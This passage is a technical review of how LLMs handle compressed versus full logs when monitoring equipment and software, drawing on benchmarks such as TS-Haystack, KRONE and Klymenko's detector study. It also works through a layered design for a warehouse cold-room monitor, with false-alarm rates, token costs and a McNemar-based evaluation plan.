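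Oin also ran a version in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the reduced log and could then use tools to search and read the original. The table compares the model's scores with and without these tools.

| What the model received | Average tokens | Score, one call | Score, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 275,248 | 0.368 | 0.688 |
| Lines matching failure patterns, or a shorter extract if there were too many | 19,844 | 0.679 | 0.747 |
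| Last 200 lines | 6,108 | 0.624 | 0.710 |
| Summary written by GPT-5-mini | – | 0.686 | 0.749 |
| Very short extract | 810 | 0.262 | 0.689 |

In a single call, reducing the log about 14-fold nearly doubled the score, but reducing it 340-fold gave a worse result than using the full log. Across the three models that Oin tested without tools, the shortest extracts also led to confident errors in 13% of cases, compared with none for the full logs.

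Full logs scored low partly because of the models' limits. Claude models tended to give no diagnosis when the input exceeded about 120,000 tokens, and many full logs were longer than that. A current model with a one-million-token window could read far more of these logs.

Tools let a model search the original log and recover most of what a bad summary had left out, so the choice of reduction mattered much less. All 11 methods scored between 0.688 and 0.749 with tools, compared with 0.249 to 0.670 in single calls averaged over three models. A good summary still saved some searching. A model made an average of 2.6 tool calls per case when it started from the shortest extract and 0.37 when it started from the GPT-5-mini summary.

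The benchmark is small, and only Oin checked the correct answers, which Claude Opus 4.7 drafted. Build logs are also unusually easy to reduce. They often contain words such as "error" and "failed", and the last 200 lines are useful because a build usually stops soon after it fails. In the warehouse, the last 200 lines cover 17 minutes, so they would be useless for a fault on day 9.

Other work on system logs provides less evidence about accuracy. *LogSieve* (2026) describes a method that removed 40% of the tokens from build logs. With the shortened logs, GPT-4o chose the same failure type as it had from the full logs in 16 of 20 cases. The test measured agreement, so either answer could have been right in the other four cases.

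*Scalable and Efficient Large-Scale Log Analysis with LLMs* (2025) describes a much larger reduction. A client's log for three days in July 2023 had 425,000 lines, slightly more than the warehouse's three-week log, and the paper's tool selected 74 of them. The client found the resulting report useful. But the case study does not compare its diagnosis with one made from the full log, so it is unclear whether the discarded lines contained another fault.

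Ma and colleagues found in their review that the most effective systems for summarising logs select or organise the material before giving it to the LLM. *KRONE* (2026) describes one such approach, which builds summaries of long sequences from summaries of short ones.

### Ten questions about recordings of up to 24 hours

Zumarraga, Kaar and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Haystack*, tested models designed to read raw measurements directly, on recordings from 100 seconds to 24 hours long. Their benchmark has ten tasks:

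| Task | Question |
|---|---|
| Existence | Did a certain event occur? |
| Localisation | When did it occur? |
| Counting | How many times did it occur? |
| Ordering | Did one event come before another? |
| State query | What was the general state at the time of an event? |
| Antecedent | What came immediately before an event? |
| Comparison | What was the longest or shortest period with or without an activity? |
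| Multi-hop | When did, say, the third event of one kind after an event of another kind occur? |
| Anomaly detection | Is there an anomaly? |
| Anomaly localisation | Is there an anomaly, and if so, when? |

The recordings come from four public data sets:

| Data set | What it records | Measurements | Lengths tested | Examples of anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture24 | Wrist movement of 151 people | 100 a second | 100 seconds to 2 hours | Sitting during an active period |
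| Sleep PSG | Brain, breathing and other signals from 994 sleepers | 100 a second | 100 seconds to 9 hours | Interrupted breathing |
| LTAF | Heart signals in 84 recordings | 128 a second | 100 seconds to 2 hours | Abnormal heartbeats |
| UK-DALE | Total electricity use of three homes | One every 6 seconds | 15 minutes to 24 hours | A wash cycle cut short |

In the wrist movement and electricity data, the researchers inserted real segments from elsewhere in the recordings so they could control what happened and when. A classifier trained to detect the inserted segments in the wrist data by their joins did no better than chance. For sleep and heart signals, the researchers used unaltered recordings, because a heartbeat or a stage of sleep depends on what comes before and after it.

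### Two hours in 64 vectors

OpenTSLM-Flamingo, one of the models tested, compresses every recording into 64 learned vectors, whatever its length. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder divides the recording into short patches and turns each one into a vector.
2. Each of 64 learned queries draws on all the patches and combines them into a single new vector. Training determines what each query emphasises.
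3. The language model receives the 64 new vectors instead of the patches.

At 100 measurements a second, two hours contain 720,000 measurements per channel. With four measurements in each patch, that makes 180,000 patches, and the compression factor is

180,000 ÷ 64 ≈ 2,800

Unlike dictionary encoding, this step can't be reversed. Zumarraga and colleagues suspected that it would lose the details needed to say when something happened. (They replaced the model's usual encoder in their tests, so the exact factor there may have been different.)

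The table shows accuracy on localisation, the simplest question about time. An answer counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true periods is at least a quarter of the total time they cover. The guessing column gives the expected score for a period of the right length placed at random. The last column gives GPT-5.4's accuracy when it received the true list of events as text.

| Recording | Length | Guessing | 64 vectors | True event list |
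|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist movement | 100 seconds | 0.08 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Wrist movement | 2 hours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Sleep | 15 minutes | 0.17 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Sleep | 9 hours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Heart signals | 100 seconds | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Heart signals | 2 hours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Electricity | 15 minutes | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Electricity | 24 hours | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.92 |

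The 64-vector model's accuracy fell sharply on long recordings, but even on short ones it was close to chance for most of the data and clearly above chance only for electricity. Accuracy on multi-hop questions about the electricity data, which also ask for a time, fell similarly, from 0.25 to 0.03.

Performance fell less on longer recordings when questions had only a few possible answers. When asked about the heart's rhythm at a particular moment, the model scored 0.97 on 100-second recordings and 0.91 on two-hour ones. The researchers suspect that it had learned which states are common and which tend to follow each other, so it could often answer correctly without locating the moment. A model that monitored a compressor this way would usually be right to report that it was running, but would miss a rare stoppage.

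### Whether the vectors caused the collapse

The electricity data provide a partial test because their low sampling rate let the researchers include models that do not compress each recording into a fixed number of vectors. One of them, ChatTS, gives the language model more vectors as the recording gets longer. Its localisation accuracy still fell from 0.31 at 15 minutes to 0.07 at 24 hours, almost the same drop as the 64-vector model's.

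The 64-vector model also performed poorly on short recordings, where heavy compression can't explain the errors. A 15-minute electricity recording has only 150 measurements, or about two per vector, yet the model located only a third of the events.

ChatTime, which turns each measurement into its own token, did better, scoring 0.51 at 15 minutes and 0.40 at two hours, when the 64-vector model scored 0.19. But training also adjusted ChatTime's language model and not those in the other three, so the advantage may not come from keeping every measurement. ChatTime also ran out of memory on longer electricity recordings and on all the faster signals. All four models used a small language model with about 1 billion parameters.

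### What a perfect event list shows

When given the true event list, a condition Zumarraga and colleagues call the oracle, GPT-5.4 averaged between 0.93 and 0.97 across all tasks at every length. These scores show that a strong LLM can answer the questions from a suitably compressed record.

An event list is a very compressed record. The electricity data contain 14,400 measurements a day but only about 29 appliance events. The oracle therefore had a short, clean text to read even for a 24-hour recording, so its steady scores are weak evidence of how GPT-5.4 would handle a long raw log.

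The list also came from the annotations that the researchers used to write the questions and determine the answers, so it contained details that someone had already identified as relevant, as did the focused prompts in *Context Rot*.

The oracle and 64-vector conditions used language models of very different sizes, and the oracle had no signals to interpret, so the gap between their results does not measure the harm done by compression.

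A good average can also hide a decline on one type of question. On the sleep data, the oracle's score on multi-hop questions, which required finding one event and then counting others before or after it, fell from 0.82 at 15 minutes to 0.68 at nine hours. GPT-5.4 became less reliable at these questions even with a perfect list.

### An agent that makes its own event list

Zumarraga and colleagues also built ARTS, an agent that has to produce the list itself. A specialised classifier first labels each short piece of the recording. Software then merges neighbouring pieces with the same label and lists them with their times. GPT-5.4 reads this list and can make up to 15 requests to re-examine particular periods before it answers.

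ARTS had the highest average accuracy on all four data sets at the shortest length and on three at the longest. It located 73% of events in 15-minute electricity recordings and 44% in 24-hour ones, far more than the 64-vector model. But its accuracy also fell the most overall, with reported drops of 19 percentage points on heart signals, 31 on sleep and 17 on electricity.

Two of these figures compare different sets of tasks. At 100 seconds, the sleep data had only the two anomaly tasks, while at nine hours they had eight, most of them new. The researchers' statistical tests use the same tasks at both lengths and give smaller losses.

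| Recording | Longest recording | Reported loss | Loss on the same tasks | Accuracy on the longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart signals | 2 hours | 19 points | 14.9 points | 0.41 |
| Sleep | 9 hours | 31 points | 20.5 points (from 15 minutes) | 0.24 |
| Electricity | 24 hours | 17 points | 16.9 points | 0.43 |
| Wrist movement | 2 hours | None | None | 0.42 |

The losses are still large, and the classifier probably contributed to them. ARTS and the oracle used the same LLM and gave it a similar kind of list, but the lists from ARTS contained mistakes. Its sleep classifier labelled 74.6% of 30-second periods correctly. An average night in the data has about 925 such periods, so roughly 235 would have the wrong label. One wrong label in the middle of a long stretch of deep sleep can split the stretch in two, which changes both the count and the longest duration. Zumarraga and colleagues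 suggest that longer lists may also contribute by making it harder for the LLM to attend to the relevant entries.

### An anomaly that the event list hides

Anomaly detection in the electricity data shows what even an accurate list can leave out. Half marks can be earned here by guessing.

| Length | ChatTime, every measurement | 64 vectors | ARTS | True event list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
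| 1 hour | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| 2 hours | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 9 hours | Out of memory | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 24 hours | Out of memory | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

ChatTime, which took every measurement as input, did much better than both the 64-vector model and ARTS, and nearly matched the oracle at 15 minutes. Its extra training may explain part of the difference, as with localisation.

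The oracle's scores were also lower than on most other tasks, probably because its list of true events gave each event's type, start and end but not its power. The researchers created some anomalies by cutting an appliance's cycle short and others by multiplying its power by 1.5 to 2.5. The list would show that a wash stopped after 30 minutes, but not that a microwave drew twice its usual power.

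The ARTS lists included each event's peak power, so missing measurements do not fully explain why ARTS failed. It may have mislabelled the altered appliances, or GPT-5.4 may have lacked information about the peak to expect from each one. Similarly, a list showing that the warehouse compressor ran from 02:00 to 02:40 would be incomplete without the current it drew and the current it normally draws.

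## What this means for monitors that cover weeks of logs

A monitor can compress the log and still keep the full version to query. Ordinary software can process every event, and an LLM can read a compact record of what the software found. The full log can stay in a database for the LLM to query. Researchers have tested most of these parts separately, usually on other kinds of data, but apparently no one has tested them together on weeks of sensor events.

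### A layered monitor for the warehouse

In the warehouse, such a monitor could work as follows each night:

1. Detectors, small programs that each check for one kind of fault, go through all 17,280 of the day's events. One compares readings with fixed limits, and another compares the log with the reporting schedule to find missing readings. Others look for a thermometer that never changes, a heater that starts before the compressor stops, a room that warms with its door shut, and a recovery time that grows from week to week.
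2. Software writes a table of statistics for each sensor and a list of every alarm and change of state.
3. Every row of the table and the list names the sensor and the period it covers, so a query can return the original readings.
4. The LLM reads the table and the list, fetches the readings it needs and writes an explanation for the technician.

Hourly statistics for all 21 days would take 483,840 tokens, a length at which models still lose accuracy on questions that combine many events. Hourly statistics for the latest day and daily statistics for the previous 20 would take 23,040 + 19,200 = 42,240 tokens. The compression factor is about 172, and the older days still provide a baseline for detecting slow drift.

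| Design choice | Where researchers have tested it | Status for weeks of sensor events |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors identify the cause and the LLM explains it | Short simulated sensor incidents | Partly tested |
| An LLM writes the detectors | Software logs, time series | Inferred |
| The LLM reads statistics or event lists | Short sensor records, build logs | Inferred |
| Entries point back to the original records | Chat histories | Inferred |
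| The LLM builds summaries from summaries of smaller parts | Software logs, but only together with other changes | Inferred |
| The LLM queries the stored log | Cloud failures at a known time | Inferred when the time is unknown |

*Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes an alternative for a warehouse without the labelled faults that CodeAD needs. An LLM repeatedly edits and tests a detection program, and the finished detector then fits itself to each new series without labels.

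The table should also show what is missing from it. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) proposes that every query result include its source and whether it is complete. In the warehouse, a row could read "11 of 12 readings received", and a list cut off after 100 events could include the total number of events.

Software should also calculate durations and sequences in advance where it can, because agents that query data can get them wrong. In one example from *Generating Expressive and Customizable Evals for Timeseries Data Analysis Agents with AgentFuel* (2026), an agent had to find the average time between a sensor crossing a threshold and needing maintenance, and it gave a wrong answer in all three runs.

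### Whether the detectors or the LLM should name the cause

In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, Klymenko (2026) tested the division of work between detectors and an LLM on 260 incidents from simulated industrial equipment. In each incident, the process had changed, an instrument had failed, or something had corrupted the data on its way to the log. The detectors identified the right cause in 90.0% of incidents. Klymenko then asked four LLMs to identify the cause, either from the detectors' evidence without the verdict or from the 21 to 80 readings around the event.

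| Model | Correct from the detectors' evidence | Correct from the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.5% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.2% | 38.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 52.3% | 41.2% |

Given only the readings, Llama and the smaller Qwen model attributed all but one or two incidents to the instrument. These are small, old models, however, and the incidents came from the detectors' own benchmark. The sample included only events that the detectors had detected, so it doesn't show how many faults the detectors miss. In tests by Bi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra ran its own analysis code and identified the faulty component in 87% of cloud failures. Klymenko's result is therefore a good reason not to let a small local model decide the cause, but a weaker reason to restrict a leading model.

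In the other half of the study, the LLMs received the detectors' verdict and only had to explain it. Software checked each explanation against six rules, for example that it named the same cause and used only numbers from the evidence. A number x written with d decimal places passed if the evidence contained a number a such that

|x − a| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

If the evidence contained 4.83, "4.8" passed, because the difference of 0.03 was below the limit of 0.05. If an explanation broke a rule or the model's server failed, the operator received a standard text instead.

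Of 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed. Klymenko checked 50 of these by hand and judged 46 faithful to the evidence. The number rule can't check what a number means, so two explanations passed even though they said a reading had been stuck for 40 seconds, when that was the time between the first alarm and the verdict.

When the detectors were wrong, every explanation that passed repeated the wrong cause. Letting the models overrule the detectors would have made the results worse. Qwen2.5 7B corrected 9 of the detectors' 26 mistakes but disagreed with 89 of their 234 correct verdicts. *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (2026), a survey, includes a sample prompt that asks the model to check whether the context supports the detector's evidence, but not to override the detector when its own evidence is weak or conflicting.

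### Summaries that point back to the record

In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used questions about long chats to test summaries that link to the original record. Each summary entry linked to pages of about 1,000 tokens. A small trained model, the router, decided whether the summaries were enough to answer a question. If not, the system read the linked pages and searched further when necessary.

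On LoCoMo, a set of 1,540 questions, accuracy was 75.5% with summaries alone, 85.1% with the router, and 87.3% when the system went to the original pages every time. The router used 46% fewer input tokens than always going to the original pages, even counting the tokens for its own decisions. Without the links, the system could still search all the pages and reached 83.6%, so most of the gain over summaries came from keeping the original record. The links added only 1.5 points overall, but they raised accuracy from 77.5% to 81.7% on questions that the router sent to the original pages.

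The router caught only 71.7% of the questions that needed the original record. Zhu and colleagues found that it often accepted a summary that was on the right topic but lacked the necessary detail. A summary that describes a stuck thermometer's readings as steady would be even harder to catch, so the warehouse needs a detector that flags stuck readings.

A stricter rule would require the model to read the original rows before it names any cause. *EnSIMem* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents' memories, using its index only as an "address system" for finding evidence, not as evidence. The cold-room investigation described earlier needed only about 2,800 tokens of readings, so the rule would add few tokens.

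### KRONE: splitting a log into a hierarchy

*KRONE*, a February 2026 paper from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, ByteDance and the University of Arizona, describes a system that divides software logs into small parts and summarises them from the bottom up. It works in five steps:

1. An LLM finds the entity, action and status in the fixed wording of each type of message. In "Open session started", these are the session, opening and started.
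2. Software divides each stretch of the log into three levels: the order of the entities, the order of actions within each entity, and the order of statuses within each action.
3. It stores every short sequence that occurs in normal logs.
4. It compares the short sequences in a new log with the stored ones, starting with the statuses, and accepts those it recognises.
5. An LLM summarises each unknown sequence, using the summaries of its parts where they exist. It then judges the sequence by comparing its summary with those of similar normal sequences.

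The system stores the LLM's verdicts for reuse and stops at the first abnormal part. *IOAgent* (2026), a tool for diagnosing slow data access on supercomputers, has a similar structure. It summarises a log module by module and merges the results in a tree.

The table shows F1 scores on three public logs and one from ByteDance's cloud service. In the first column, software flags any whole sequence that did not occur in the training data. The second applies the same matching to KRONE's smaller parts, and the third adds the LLM.

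| Log | Matching whole sequences | Matching parts | Matching parts, plus LLM | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | 71.8% | 86.8% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| BGL | 52.7% | 93.2% | 96.3% | 93.2% |
| Thunderbird | 22.2% | 62.4% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| ByteDance | 42.5% | 88.0% | 92.8% | 82.8% |

Dividing the log raised the scores by 15 to 45 points, while the LLM added 2 to 13. On the three public logs, the number of LLM requests was 1.1% to 3.3% of the number of sequences tested. On a smaller sample of HDFS, KRONE made 496 LLM calls and scored 95.9%, while a system that sent every sequence to the LLM made 27,316 calls and scored 56.9%.

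No experiment isolates the effect of the summaries. The closest one adds the whole LLM stage, which includes the summaries, the normal examples and the LLM's judgement. Without normal examples, the LLM stage did little better than matching alone on most of the logs, and on HDFS it missed more anomalies. The examples may therefore matter more than the summaries. To separate their effects, researchers could give the LLM the same sequences and examples once as summaries and once in the original wording.

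KRONE would need changes for the warehouse because it ignores the numbers in each message. It would treat a thermometer line with 4.00 °C the same as one with 40.0 °C. Detectors would first have to turn readings into events such as "cold room above limit" or "compressor stopped". KRONE could then flag a heater that started before the compressor stopped, because that order would be new.

Monitors should check logs at several levels, because the level where anomalies show up can differ between logs. In BGL, 98% of the detected anomalies showed up in the statuses, while in the ByteDance log 97% showed up in the order of the entities. A warehouse monitor that checked each sensor separately could miss faults that involve several sensors.

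### Five false alarms for one real one

Suppose the monitor checks the whole warehouse once an hour and one real anomaly occurs in the three weeks. The monitor raises an alarm in 1% of normal hours, which is its false alarm rate.

- Hourly windows: 24 × 21 = 504
- False alarms: 503 × 0.01 ≈ 5
- Real alarms: 1, if the monitor detects the anomaly

About five alarms in six are then false. If the monitor checks each of the 60 sensors separately, it makes 30,240 checks in three weeks and raises about 302 false alarms, or 14 a day. To raise only one in that time, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.003%.

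A technician who has checked a hundred false alarms may not look carefully at the one that is real, even if the total number is manageable. The 302 alarms in three weeks average only 0.6 an hour. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, industry guidelines put the most that one operator can manage at an average of 12 new alarms an hour.

Results from software logs can make a detector look better than it would be in the warehouse, because anomalies are often more frequent in those logs. *LogCDM* (2026) gives anomaly rates of about 1% to 3% for two common data sets, while one abnormal hour in 504 is 0.2%. In *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion*, Peng, Chathoth and Lee (2025) had Mistral 7B label single log lines without extra information. Its precision was 82.9% on a sample from the Spirit supercomputer, where 67% of lines were abnormal,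 but only 3.9% on Thunderbird, where 1.4% were abnormal. It caught every anomaly on both, and its implied false alarm rate was higher on Spirit, at about 41% compared with 35%, so precision was lower on Thunderbird because anomalies were rarer there.

A second check can remove many false alarms. Peng and colleagues had the model recheck the lines it had flagged, this time with similar past lines and explanations of why each was normal or abnormal. On Thunderbird, Mistral still caught all 28 anomalies, and its precision rose to 93.3%. Llama 3.1 8B also caught all 28, but its precision reached only 23.9%. The method used 20,000 labelled lines from the same system, and a new warehouse would not have these.

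Longer reference material did not help. On BGL, Mistral's precision was 99.4% with explanations that an LLM had written from a short summary of the log's documentation, and 87.2% with explanations written from the full text. A manual for the cold room may also need shortening before it goes into a prompt.

Another option is to require an alarm in two consecutive hours. This would reduce the 302 false alarms to about three if they were independent, but false alarms tend to cluster, for example during a long delivery, so the reduction would probably be smaller. The rule would also hide a single reading of 40 °C.

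### What the layers cost

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The table shows the cost of three weeks of the warehouse log at the input price.

| What the model reads | Input tokens | Input cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full log once, over eight calls | 7,257,600 | $58.06 |
| Hourly counts | 120,960 | $0.97 |
| Hourly statistics for one day, daily for 20 | 42,240 | $0.34 |
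| Readings for 303 alarms, at 2,800 tokens each | 848,400 | $6.79 |

Rereading the previous three weeks every night would cost about $21,000 a year with the full log and $123 with the mixed statistics. Follow-up questions are cheaper because recently processed text costs $0.20 per million tokens to read again. A second question about the full log could add about $1.45 in input costs, not counting any storage charge.

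The model's output can cost more than its input. If the model reasons for 10,000 tokens about each of the 303 alarms, the output costs $121, twice as much as reading the full log once. Better detectors may therefore save more money than shorter prompts.

Compression is harder to avoid for larger systems. *CodeAD*, by Huang and colleagues, cites an older estimate that having GPT-4 read 200 million log lines, an hour's output from a large system, would cost $60,000. Those lines come to two billion tokens, which would still cost $16,000 at Fable 5.2's input price.

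### Four versions of the same log

A controlled test could show whether compression helps a particular monitor, and why. The full warehouse log is too long for one call, but the cold room's four sensors produce only 483,840 tokens in 21 days. Researchers could plant known anomalies in many such logs and give the model each log in four versions:

| Version | Contents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Every reading | 483,840 |
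| Compressed | Hourly statistics | 32,256 |
| Padded | The same statistics plus irrelevant text | 483,840 |
| Extract | An exact copy of the events needed for the diagnosis | About 2,000 |

The compressed and padded versions contain the same information about the fault, so a difference in accuracy between them measures the harm from length. The full and padded versions have the same length, so a difference between them mainly measures the harm from lost information. Together, they explain the overall effect of compression:

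compressed − full = (compressed − padded) − (full − padded)

Suppose the model finds 60% of the anomalies in the full version, 65% in the compressed one and 50% in the padded one. Length lowers the score by 15 points and lost information lowers it by 10, so compression gains 5 points overall. If the model scores 90% on the extract, better selection could raise the compressed score by up to 25 points. If it also fails on the extract, the problem is probably its reasoning or its knowledge of the equipment.

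The padding must not restore the missing readings or add another fault. Readings from a healthy room at another site, labelled as such, would resemble a real log. But they might confuse the model more than the cold room's own readings do, so a second run with neutral filler would be useful. The test also needs logs without anomalies, because otherwise a model that always raised an alarm would get a perfect score. The Hitachi study has a similar problem.

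Because each version uses the same cases, only those on which two versions disagree help to show which is better. The McNemar test compares the two kinds of disagreement. If p is the share of cases on which the versions disagree and d is the difference in their accuracy, the number of cases needed is

n = [1.96 × √p + 0.84 × √(p − d²)]² ÷ d²

*Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* uses this formula. The medical study compared two screening tools on the same patients. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size.

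If two versions disagree on 20% of cases, with only the first right in 15% and only the second right in 5%, then p = 0.20 and d = 0.10. The formula gives about 155 cases, of which around 31 would be disagreements. If the split were 12% and 8%, the test would need about 980 cases. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the standard and "mid-p" versions of the test have considerably more power than the exact conditional version.

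Running all four versions of 155 logs through Fable 5.2 would cost about $1,240 in input. If the logs were divided equally among the five kinds of anomaly, there would be only 31 of each. That could be enough to show that a compressor hides every stuck thermometer, but detecting a smaller effect on one kind of anomaly would require more cases of that kind.
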